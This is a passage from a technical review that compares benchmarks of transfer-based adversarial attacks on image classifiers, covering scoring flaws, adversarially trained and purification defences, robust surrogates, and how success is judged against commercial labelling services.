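| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 86.8 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 19.7 | 13.0 | 70.0 | 45.2 |

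Wang and colleagues conclude that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones, and they describe Everywhere as the best. But in their own table, L2T beats Everywhere by 16 points on VGG-16 and 18 on ViT. L2T learns how to combine image transformations as the attack runs, and its designers built it for untargeted attacks.

A method's untargeted success rate is a poor predictor of its targeted success rate. BSR, DeCoWA and L2T all fool VGG-16 on at least 95% of images when any wrong label counts, but their targeted rates range from 20.7% to 80.5%.

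Attacks that train a generator to produce perturbations are also competitive. One of them, M3D, reaches 89.2% on VGG-16 and 32.5% on ViT. These attacks need extra data and training for the chosen labels. *S4ST* (2024) reports an average of 77.7% without extra data, using an attack built on image scaling, but it tested ten chosen labels under a different set-up.

The 22.8% result on VGG-16 probably understates how well the logit loss can work. In this benchmark, it fooled its own surrogate on only 57.2% of images, whereas Byun and colleagues used the same loss with random resizing and reached 98.0% on theirs. The loss itself can therefore do better, and the benchmark's implementation or settings may be holding it back. The surrogates may also differ. CFM did much worse on VGG-16 than in its original paper but five times better on ViT, which a faulty implementation wouldn't easily explain.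 Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, and these could change which target models are easy to fool.

### The adversarially trained target

Every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS scores 0.3% or less on AT, the adversarially trained model. Byun and colleagues had similarly found that ODI reached at most 1.7% on two older adversarially trained networks. The strength of the training matters, since CFM got 75.5% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist only tiny perturbations.

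OPS's 45.2% success rate on a robust model is hard to believe as it stands, because OPS forces the chosen label on only 19.7% of images on VGG-16, which has no defence. OPS chains random image operations and adds heavy noise, so its perturbations might contain the broad, visible patterns that robust models respond to, but this would have to more than double its success rate.

A scoring error could also explain the targeted OPS results on the defended models. The only success formula Wang and colleagues print counts any wrong label. They can't have used it for the other targeted attacks on AT, which would then have scored around 40%, as untargeted I-FGSM does. If they used it for OPS on the defended models, its 45.2% on AT would be only about five points above that level. The NRP results also fit this explanation, with 48.8% for targeted OPS and 42.3% for untargeted I-FGSM. The DiffPure results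 fit less well, with 39.1% for targeted OPS and 8.7% for untargeted I-FGSM, although OPS is unusually strong there in untargeted attacks. Counting how many of AT's wrong answers were the chosen label would settle the question.

### "Almost never transfer"

In 2016 Liu and colleagues wrote that targeted images made with existing methods "almost never transfer with their target labels". Their single-surrogate attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time. L2T also used a single surrogate, with smaller perturbations, and reached 80.5% on VGG-16, so the low early rates were mostly due to the attacks used at the time.

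The old claim still fits the adversarially trained model, if OPS's result is an error, and simple attacks from an unsuitable surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and 200 steps of cross-entropy, Zeng and colleagues got the chosen label on an average of 0.2% of images across four other networks.

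## Re-tests of many attacks under one protocol

The researchers who introduce an attack also choose its rivals, its surrogates and everyone's settings. Comparisons that run many attacks in one set-up take most of those choices away from them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, looked at the original papers of 23 attacks. None compared more than 11 attacks, only about half of the comparisons used fair settings, and none reported how much results varied between runs. (The first author also led the work on the logit loss.)

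The people who run these comparisons aren't always neutral. The 2026 benchmark tested an attack by its own lead author, and TA-Bench, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, tested LinBP, an attack by three of the four researchers who ran it.

### How the protocols differ

Three of the comparisons test many kinds of transfer attack on ImageNet, with different rules:

| | TA-Bench | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
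|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | more than 30 | 23 | more than 100 |
| Images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps (untargeted) | 100 | 10 or 50 | 10 |
| Transformed copies per step | one | five | set separately in the code |
| Main surrogate | each of ten models | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |

Li and colleagues use the widest range of surrogates, including recent convolutional networks, four vision transformers and a network with neither convolutions nor attention. Attacks that change the gradient calculation generally transferred better from transformers than from traditional convolutional networks. A ranking made only with ResNet-50 may therefore leave out an attacker's best option.

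*BlackboxBench* (2023, journal version 2025) puts 30 transfer attacks and 29 attacks that query the target in one code base, and reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. The shared code lets researchers change one part of an attack and keep the rest, which is hard to do with code from 30 separate papers.

### Does the earliest transformation attack still win?

The re-tests differ most on DI, the 2018 attack that randomly resizes and pads the image. Zhao and colleagues found that DI beats every similar later attack they tested when all use the same number of copies. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 13 of the 18 other transformation attacks have a higher average than DI, some by more than 20 points.

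Part of this clash arises because the two groups tested different attacks. Zhao and colleagues compared DI with only four others: TI (shifts), SI (brightness), VT (the random noise from variance tuning) and Admix (mixing in another photograph). They did not test BSR, L2T, OPS or the other attacks at the top of the 2026 ranking. So the groups disagree only about a few older attacks, mainly Admix and VT.

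Both groups used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The gradient counts for Wang and colleagues are based on the assumption that each attack ran at its published setting, because they specify the number of copies only in their code. Success rates are percentages.

| Attack | Gradients (Zhao) | VGG-19 | ViT | Gradients (Wang) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 250 | 99.1 | 36.9 | 10 | 71.0 | 27.5 |
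| TI | 250 | 96.1 | 34.5 | 10 | 57.9 | 15.3 |
| SI | 250 | 85.6 | 29.5 | 50 | 70.2 | 24.5 |
| VT | 250 | 92.5 | 35.9 | 210 | 70.8 | 31.9 |
| Admix | 250 | 83.5 | 26.5 | 150 | 79.9 | 32.5 |

With equal computation, DI comes first and Admix last. At the published settings, Admix comes first, but it uses 15 times as many gradients as DI.

Zhao and colleagues give one comparison that isolates the number of copies, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. When both attacks used 20 copies, DI succeeded on 76.46% of images and VT on 68.62%, a difference of nearly eight points. With only one copy, DI succeeded on 65.38%, so a paper introducing VT could report a three-point improvement by comparing VT with 20 copies to DI with one. At the 50 steps they use for these attacks, one copy requires 50 gradients per image and 20 copies require 1,000.

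The two tests also differ in how they implement the attacks. Zhao and colleagues reduce each attack to its core technique, so their Admix lacks the brightness copies in the original. This makes the comparison of techniques cleaner, but it doesn't test Admix as anyone would use it. For TI, they shift the image, while Wang and colleagues smooth the gradient, a shortcut that Li and colleagues found less effective. That probably explains why TI is close behind DI in one test and far behind it in the other.

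Momentum is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues add these transformations to MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, while Zhao and colleagues test them without it. But the order of the attacks hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues added momentum as a check.

The number of steps could matter more. With one copy and ten steps, DI uses at most ten random versions of the image, and some are unaltered. Zhao and colleagues found that transformation attacks were still improving after ten steps, while momentum attacks had peaked by then and sometimes got worse afterwards. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps, because any single step count can favour one kind of attack.

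Even with the same number of copies, DI does not lead on every target. It is only one point ahead of VT on ViT, and it trails VT on the defended target DiffPure, 16.1% to 19.1%.

Zhao and colleagues' explanation for DI's lead is also weak. They measured how much each transformation changes the surrogate's top logit. The average change was 0.23 for DI and −0.035 for Admix, and below 0.002 for the other three. They conclude that DI produces the most varied images and Admix the least varied. But these are signed averages, so rises and falls cancel out, and Admix's change is the second largest if the sign is ignored. VT also changes the logit less than SI does but transfers better.

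### What equal copies would do to the newer attacks

In the table by Wang and colleagues, DEM, the variant of DI that uses several resized copies per step, averages 68.1%, compared with 49.6% for DI and 56.6% for Admix. This is some indirect evidence that resizing still beats mixing and brightness changes when it uses more copies, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues.

The newer attacks have a smaller lead over DEM than over DI. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, is 24 points ahead of DI but only six ahead of DEM. L2T is eight points ahead of DEM, and OPS is 23 points ahead, though OPS averages 26 gradients per step by default. Local and combined transformations therefore seem to be a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the comparison with DI suggests. DEM and DI also use different resizing factors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of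 copies, and neither group ran the newer attacks with a matched number of gradients per step.

Wang and colleagues also point out that several later attacks fail to beat DEM. But without reported gradient counts, readers can't tell whether one attack beats another because its method is better or because it uses more computation.

### The same model names, different results

Both groups ran MI-FGSM from a ResNet-50 with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, so we can use it to compare the two set-ups. It fooled Inception-v3 on 55.8% of images in Zhao and colleagues' test and 37.4% in Wang and colleagues' test. On ViT, the rates were 31.4% and 14.5%. The method of counting can't explain why Wang and colleagues' rates are lower, since they also count images that the target mislabels without any attack, which should raise their rates.

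Different weights are the most likely cause, though the images differ too. Two models called "ResNet-50" share an architecture but may have been trained differently, and the newer weights that Wang and colleagues recommend may make a worse surrogate than the older ones used in many earlier papers. An attack's published success rate therefore means little unless the exact weights of the surrogate and target are known.

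The gap is much larger for FIA, the attack that suppresses important features. Zhao and colleagues report 88.4% on Inception-v3 and 61.8% on ViT, compared with Wang and colleagues' 40.2% and 12.6%, so a ResNet-50 can evidently be a good surrogate for FIA. Zhao and colleagues ran 50 steps and attacked the second of the network's four blocks, after finding that the last block transferred much worse. Different weights alone probably don't explain FIA's 48-point gap on Inception-v3, since the gap for MI-FGSM is only 18 points. The low scores in the 2026 benchmark most likely result from the choice of layer or the number of steps.

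Implementation can also change a result within one project. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the comparison, reported that SGM fooled DenseNet-121 on 90.3% of images. In the main results of the later version, the rate is 79.1%. The 11-point difference is too large to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated their tests five times, 16 of the 23 attacks gave identical results each time, and the standard deviation for the rest was at most 1.3 points.

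### Refining an ensemble attack with queries

Some ensemble attacks send a few images to the target. The attacker makes an altered image using several surrogates, sends it to the target, and uses the output to adjust the next attempt. The papers that introduced these attacks report high success after very few queries, but this doesn't show that the queries helped, because the first image might have succeeded without any adjustment.

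In *TransferBench*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Brau, Pintor and colleagues re-tested eight attacks published between 2019 and 2025. The attacks' designers had used between 3 and 20 surrogates. A pool of 20 makes success easier because one of the surrogates may closely resemble the target. The team compared the attacks with baselines that never query the target, including a plain average over the surrogates.

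*TransferBench* uses 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in three groups: surrogates similar to the target, surrogates of different kinds, and robust targets. The existing attacks did worse than the baselines in all three groups, and the paper reports "little to no benefit" from refining the attack with queries.

This fits the 2026 benchmark, where more elaborate ways of combining four surrogates mostly failed to beat equal weighting. Plausibly, this is because adjusting an ensemble can only use information the surrogates already contain. Equal weighting is usually enough to exploit the target's weaknesses if the surrogates share them, and a few responses from the target can't supply the missing information if they don't.

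The result applies to attacks that use a few queries to steer an ensemble. It isn't evidence against using thousands of queries on one image, or millions to train a surrogate, both of which can work without a good surrogate to start with.

### Faults in the scoring

Including the surrogate in an average can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the table by Wang and colleagues, single-step FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGS²M, a variant of I-FGSM that takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, averages 31.4%. But I-FGS²M fools the surrogate on 99.8% of images and FGSM on only 49.2%. Without the surrogate, FGSM averages 28.7% and I-FGS²M averages 25.7%, so FGSM transfers better.

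The definition of success also varies. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label after the attack, while *BlackboxBench* counts any change in the target's predicted label. Suppose a target labels a photograph of a dog "cat" before the attack. If the label is still "cat" afterwards, only Wang and colleagues count a success. If it changes to "dog", only *BlackboxBench* does, even though the perturbation has corrected the mistake.

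The simplest remedy is to use only images that every target labels correctly, as Li and colleagues do. Another is to report each target's accuracy on the original images, as Zhao and colleagues do. Their figures show that a basic attack with a 22.1% success rate on an adversarially trained model did not raise the model's error rate, because the model already mislabels 22.2% of the unaltered images.

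Few tests handle images as a real service would. Saving an altered image rounds its pixel values, so researchers who score the unsaved version are testing an image that nobody could send as an ordinary file. The effect is probably small at a budget of 16 levels, but saving and reloading every image before the test easily avoids it.

Resizing and cropping can weaken transfer attacks. Many papers feed the altered image straight into the target, whereas preprocessing for a deployed ResNet-50 typically enlarges it to 256 pixels and crops the centre. Li and colleagues restored each target's normal preprocessing and found that average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%, which removed about an eighth of the errors.

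Suya and colleagues question whether attacks can be compared fairly when their users know different things. One query attack had seemed weaker than a rival that used surrogate models. When they gave it surrogate models too, the claim that the rival was stronger no longer held. They also argue that researchers should include running time on the attacker's own machine when they judge an attack, since some attacks succeed much more often if they run longer.

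### The same budget, different visibility

A budget of 16/255 limits how much any pixel value can change but not how many values change by that much, so two attacks can stay within it and make changes that look very different. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) noticed this problem and added a measure of structural similarity to their re-test of three attacks in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*.

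Zhao and colleagues used five measures on all 23 attacks. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the root-mean-square change $r$ across the image's pixel values:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{r}$$

A PSNR of 28.1 corresponds to a typical change of about ten levels, and 24.2 to nearly 16. Another measure, LPIPS, compares two images using a neural network's features, and a higher value means a more noticeable difference. The table converts the study's PSNR figures into levels and adds success rates. PGD is the basic iterative attack, and CDA and BIA train a generator to produce perturbations. According to the 2022 version of the study, the generators used a ResNet-152 surrogate and the other attacks used a ResNet-50, so the generators' success rates aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

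| Attack | Typical change (levels) | LPIPS | VGG-19 (%) | ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.175 | 72.7 | 21.2 |
| DI | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.1 | 36.9 |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.225 | 97.1 | 61.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.290 | 78.1 | 31.4 |
| BIA | 15.0 | 0.400 | 97.8 | 50.3 |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2 | 82.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that better transfer generally comes with more visible changes. Nearly all the attacks make more visible changes than PGD, and the generators' changes are among the most visible. DI is an important exception because it gains 26 points on VGG-19 with almost no increase in either measure shown here, although a third measure, which compares whole sets of images, got worse.

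Much of momentum's gain may come from its more visible changes to the image. Zhao and colleagues also ran MI-FGSM at half the budget, where its typical change was 6.3 levels and it fooled VGG-19 on 59.9% of images. Linear interpolation between its two results gives about 68% at ten levels, below PGD's 72.7%. On ViT, it gives about 24%, slightly above PGD's 21.2%. These estimates are rough, and PGD ran for 50 steps while MI-FGSM ran for ten. Still, they suggest that some of momentum's advantage comes from using more of the budget, as Dong and colleagues suspected when they introduced the method.

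To check the measures against human judgement, Zhao and colleagues asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images. The students also rated the generators' images worst. However, the pairs came from only ten photographs, and the students knew about adversarial examples. They also chose the better of two altered images rather than trying to spot an altered image among ordinary ones.

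Perturbations can also reveal which attack produced them. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify the attack from the altered image. With 24 attacks to choose from, it was right 60.43% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it identified the generators' images perfectly. The wrong label can be a clue even without the image, since nearly every photograph altered by CDA was classified as "harp".

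## Experiments against adversarially robust targets

Most of the success rates so far come from undefended targets. A company can train its classifier to resist transfer attacks, usually by adversarial training.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training lowers the loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph within a budget ε:

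$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, usually a few steps of I-FGSM. The outer minimum is a normal training step on the resulting image. Training alternates between the two, so each new attack faces the latest weights.

Suppose a model recognises dogs by adding up one visible feature, worth 1 on a dog photograph, and 100 faint ones, worth 0.05 each. The total is 6. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 lowers the total by 10.1, to −4.1, which flips the label. A model that uses only the visible feature falls from 1 to 0.9 and keeps its label. Adversarial training pushes a network towards the second kind. A perturbation made on the first model transfers badly to the second, because nearly all its effect comes from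 features that the second model ignores.

The example also shows why robustness reduces accuracy. If something hides the visible feature, the first model still scores 5, while the second has no other feature to use. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of eight large ImageNet networks. On unaltered photographs, the ordinary versions averaged 78.3% accuracy and the robust ones 64.3%. Some of that gap may come from simpler training, since the robust convolutional networks were trained without data augmentation.

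Running a many-step attack at every training step is slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter's *Fast is better than free* (2020) replaces it with one FGSM step from a random starting point inside the budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, training took about 12 minutes. The network correctly labelled 83.81% of clean images and 46.06% of images altered by a many-step attack. An earlier shortcut reached similar accuracy in 785 minutes. But increasing the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 raised clean accuracy to 86.05% and cut accuracy under attack to 0.00%.

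### Ensemble adversarial training

That collapse illustrates a known danger of single-step training. A network can learn to make its own gradient misleading, which defeats FGSM without making the network any harder to fool in other ways. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues addressed this by adding training images made on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't make their gradients misleading, and the added images resemble those a transfer attacker would send.

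The method became a standard defence. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes an Inception-v3 trained this way alongside six other ImageNet defences. Similar networks were the adversarially trained targets in many of the original attack papers, and newer attacks gradually succeeded more often against them. For example, in tests of the feature-level attack NAA, the success rate from an Inception-v3 surrogate was 8.1% with MI-FGSM and 31.5% with NAA.

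The defence probably declined because its training images came from simple attacks on a few networks. The target learned to resist those perturbations, but later attacks produced different ones. Training on worst-case perturbations against the target itself doesn't require guessing which surrogate or attack someone will use.

### Mistakes made before the attack

Wang and colleagues take AT, the adversarially trained target in their 2026 benchmark, from *Fast is better than free*. AT probably makes most of its mistakes without any attack, mislabeling about 39% of unaltered images. The tables of untargeted attacks have no row for unaltered images, so this estimate is based on the attack scores. Of the 27 update rules, 16 score between 39.7% and 42.0% on AT, although they differ greatly on other targets. The lowest score for any untargeted attack is 38.4%, from a perturbation generator called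 ADA.

A robust ResNet-50 from Awad and colleagues mislabels 39.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. This is only a rough check because its weights and test images are different.

If $s$ is the reported success rate and $e$ the clean error, and perturbations never correct a mistake, the attack fools this share of the images that the target had labelled correctly:

$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

The last column below assumes a clean error of 39%, so its figures are estimates. All figures are percentages.

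| Attack | Reported success on AT | Estimated share of correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 1 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 3 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 14 |
| GRA | 49.7 | 18 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 36 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 52 |

Even MEF, the best update rule overall, makes AT misclassify only about one in seven of the images it would otherwise label correctly. A clean error of 36% would raise that estimate to 18% and DRA's to 54%, so the overall pattern doesn't depend on the exact clean error.

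OPS and DRA are real exceptions. DRA's fine-tuning penalises large gradients, so its surrogate may have become slightly robust itself. OPS uses an ordinary surrogate, but its perturbations may contain broad patterns that robust models still respond to.

The budget of 16/255 also helps the attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran OPS at 4/255 against 17 defended ImageNet models. With ordinary surrogates, OPS raised the models' average error by less than four points, from 28.34% to 32.01%, which was still the largest increase among the nine attacks they tested.

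### Robust targets at a quarter of the budget

In RobustBlack, Djilani and colleagues tested attacks with the smaller budget of 4/255 against defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and, as in *BlackboxBench*, counted any change in the target's prediction as a success, so its errors on unmodified images hardly inflate their scores.

Their first experiment compares two targets, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. They ran nine transfer attacks, including MI-FGSM, DI, TI, variance tuning, Admix, ghost networks and LGV, with an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. They also ran four attacks that query the target, two of which also use surrogates.

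LGV, which attacks copies of a network saved during extra training, changed the prediction of the ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.11% of images and that of the robust ResNet-50 on 2.92%. Djilani and colleagues highlight a fall from 87.39% to 2.17% under a 2020 defence, but those figures come from a different surrogate. They probably compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust ResNet-18, so the ResNet-50 pair is the cleaner comparison.

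A second experiment covers nine robust models. The table gives percentage success rates on the robust ResNet-50 and on a Swin-L transformer defended by adversarial training combined with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. Square searches for a perturbation using only queries, and AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks with full access to the target.

| Attack | Access to the target | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
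|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| DI | none | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| TI | none | 2.81 | 1.14 |
| LGV | none | 2.92 | 1.03 |
| Square | queries | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| AutoAttack | full | 43.84 | 25.98 |

AutoAttack finds perturbations that fool the robust ResNet-50 on 43.84% of the images, and Square finds them on 16.05% without a surrogate. An ordinary surrogate's gradient rarely leads to these perturbations, even though they exist. This fits the theory of gradient alignment better than the idea that robust models have no weaknesses within the perturbation budget.

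More computation hardly helps. In a test of longer attacks, apparently at 16/255, LGV changed 15.16% of the robust ResNet-50's predictions, and five times as many steps raised that to just 16.39%. TREMBA, which trains a generator on surrogates and then refines its output with queries, was the only surrogate-based attack to pass 30%.

Defences that rank higher on the leaderboard generally also resist transfer attacks better, but the benefit levels off, and the four best adversarially trained models barely differ. Making a network larger has no consistent effect on its resistance to these attacks.

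The defence ranked second on the leaderboard is an exception to this pattern. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy, but MI-FGSM, DI, variance tuning and several other attacks fool it more often than they fool older adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary network is the cause, because it resembles the attackers' surrogates. A high rank against full-access attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a high rank against transfer attacks.

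### Removing the perturbation first

Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans the image before classifying it. DiffPure does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. It first mixes the incoming image with random noise $z$:

$$x_{noisy} = \sqrt{a}\, x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-a}\; z$$

where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Ideally the perturbation disappears with it. A smaller $a$ buries more of the perturbation but also more of the photograph.

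The noise hides fine patterns much better than broad ones. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 16 levels is 0.125. When $a$ is 0.9, the perturbation after mixing is about 0.12 and the noise has a typical size of 0.32, so the noise dominates any single pixel. But averaged over a patch of 100 pixels, the noise shrinks to about 0.03, while a perturbation with the same sign across the patch stays at 0.12. The diffusion model may then keep the perturbation as part of the picture.

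In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM scores 8.7% on DiffPure, so DiffPure's clean error can't be much higher. MEF scores 44.3%, DRA 75.3% and OPS 88.9%. Clean error matters when comparing defences. MEF scores slightly lower on DiffPure than on AT (47.6%), but it adds about 36 points of error to DiffPure and only about nine to AT. A company that cares about total mistakes might still prefer DiffPure, which is more accurate when nobody attacks and no worse under MEF, but AT is clearly better against OPS.

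The DiffPure paper reported high robustness even to attackers with full access. Such attackers can also use transfer attacks, so at the same budget a properly run full-access test will find at least as many failures as a transfer test. The benchmark's large budget may explain part of the difference between its results and DiffPure's. The full-access attack may also have been too weak, because gradients are hard to compute through many random denoising steps. Awad and colleagues recall that earlier defences gave a similar false sense of security by hiding their gradients, until attackers adapted.

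### Training against public models

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, list three problems with existing defences against transfer: inefficient deployment, weak protection and lower accuracy on clean images. PubDef, a defence from 2024, addresses the loss of accuracy by preparing only for attackers who download a public model and run a known attack on it. The defender can download the same models, so PubDef trains the target on images made by running transfer attacks on several of them.

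This revives the idea behind ensemble adversarial training, with attacks from public models as the stated threat. The public models stay fixed during training, so the defender can prepare the altered images in advance instead of solving a new inner maximization problem at every step. PubDef resists a wide range of transfer attacks, including some from public models that it didn't train against, and keeps high accuracy on clean images.

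The dog detector example helps explain why PubDef loses little clean accuracy. Adversarial training has to guard against changes to all 100 faint features at once, in whatever direction hurts most. PubDef only has to guard against the directions that public models' perturbations take, so it can keep using more of the faint features. Because of this narrower focus, PubDef isn't designed to stop an attacker who has full access to the target or who trains a surrogate on its outputs.

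### Whether robust models make better surrogates

A defender who publishes a robust model also gives attackers a new surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing their ordinary surrogates with robust ones. Against robust targets, the average success rate rose by 6.42 or 6.49 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). On Swin-L, the success rate of the ghost networks attack rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weights of an ensemble, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. But against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates lowered the success rate by 35.19 points on average.

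On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. The attacker's choice of surrogate therefore depends on whether the target is robust, which is hard to know without querying it.

Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern across 181 models. The table shows how many percentage points each attack raised the error of defended targets above their clean error. The robust surrogate is the model with median accuracy under AutoAttack. VNI-FGSM combines variance tuning with Nesterov's look-ahead.

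| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary surrogate | CIFAR-10, robust surrogate | ImageNet, ordinary surrogate | ImageNet, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 1.67 | 8.07 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 1.88 | 7.66 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 | 2.15 | 7.61 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 3.67 | 6.77 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 | 1.94 | 2.54 |

OPS is the most successful attack with an ordinary surrogate, but not with a robust one. A suitable surrogate seems to matter more here than a sophisticated attack. On ImageNet, LGV gains the least from a robust surrogate, and both research groups suggest that its extra training at a high learning rate erases the surrogate's robustness. That would also explain why LGV, started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, still caused ordinary targets to misclassify 95.48% of images.

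Fenaux and colleagues then asked whether a more robust surrogate works better than a less robust one. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, drew one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they concluded that robustness isn't a significant factor. But with ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect. It also compares defended models only with one another, so it doesn't contradict the advantage of a defended surrogate over an ordinary one.

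A correlation would also miss a best value in the middle of the range. According to Djilani and colleagues, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon's *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that images made on ordinary networks don't transfer to adversarially trained ones, and Zhang and colleagues' *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2024) traced the effect of weak adversarial training to smoothness and gradient similarity. Those two properties could conflict, because training against small perturbations smooths the surrogate, while training against large ones may also make its gradient less similar to an ordinary target's.

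The experiments in *Defense That Attacks* fit this account. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks with a budget of only 2/255, then made images at 16/255 using momentum and gradients averaged over darkened copies. They used four small surrogates of each kind and tested 2,000 photographs on eight large targets of each kind. These are the targets' average accuracies, in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

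| Images | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64.3 | 78.3 |
| Made on ordinary surrogates | 48.1 | 32.9 |
| Made on robust surrogates | 13.2 | 26.6 |

Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates work better even against ordinary targets, contrary to the other two studies. Different perturbation budgets probably explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the budget used to train their surrogates. The other groups attacked ImageNet models at 4/255 from much more robust surrogates, and a perturbation that small may hardly fool such a surrogate, let alone another network. Training surrogates at several budgets and attacking from each at 4/255 and 16/255 would test this explanation.

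Against ordinary targets, an ordinary surrogate can work better than a robust one if it belongs to the same family as the target. Images made on an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reduced the larger EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.35%, while images made on the robust version reduced it to 22.90%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on having a surrogate from the same family.

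Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models share a reliance on meaningful parts of objects. For a photograph of an ostrich, their robust DenseNet used the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one used feather texture and background. A few such pictures are only suggestive. They also warn that adversarial training creates a shared weakness, but their models were only mildly robust. A direct attack at 5/255 already reduced the robust ResNet-50 to 8.15% accuracy, so low accuracy at 16/255 is not very surprising.

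### Keeping the defence secret

If attackers do best when they match the target's training, a company might gain by hiding whether its model is robust. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which each side chooses an ordinary or a robust model. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's total error, in per cent, is:

| | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
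| Robust surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who announces a robust model faces a robust surrogate and an error of 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by mixing. If $q$ is the probability of using the ordinary model, the attacker gains nothing from either surrogate over the other when

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 0.2153$ and an error of 36.07%. Secrecy is therefore worth about a third of a percentage point. Across all nine attacks and both datasets the gain never exceeds 1.04 points, and for seven of the 18 combinations it is zero.

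## Field tests on commercial image-labelling services

A customer of Google Cloud Vision or Amazon Rekognition uploads a picture and gets back a list of labels with confidence scores. The companies keep secret how robust their models are, which networks they use, which images they trained them on, and how they resize or compress a picture before labelling it. Preprocessing alone can weaken an attack, as Li and colleagues found with their laboratory targets. Services also change over time, so a test may not give the same result a year later.

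### Deciding what counts as success

In the ImageNet test, the surrogate and the target choose from the same 1,000 labels. Baidu's service recognises more than 100,000 categories, according to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, and commercial services usually return several labels at different levels of detail. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an unaltered photograph of a baseball, for which Amazon's service returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three labels are reasonable, but a test that checked only the top label for "baseball" would record an error.

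Suppose that after an attack, the service returns "Sphere" at 88%, "Sports" at 85% and "Baseball" at 60%. The top label has changed, so the attack succeeds under one common rule, even though "Baseball" is still listed. A stricter rule counts the attack as a success only if the correct label is missing from the top five.

Mao and colleagues use a third rule. For each class $c$ and each service, they look through the responses to unaltered images and pick out by hand a set $M_c$ of labels that fit the class. They also set a confidence threshold σ, and then

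$$c \text{ matches the response} \iff \text{some label in } M_c \text{ has a confidence above } \sigma$$

The threshold is 50% for Amazon and Google and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, because those two services give many of their labels low scores. An attack succeeds if the correct class no longer matches. The set for "baseball" includes "sports", so the attack in the example would fail even if "Baseball" disappeared from the list. Attacks look weaker than they are if the set is too broad, and stronger if it is too narrow.

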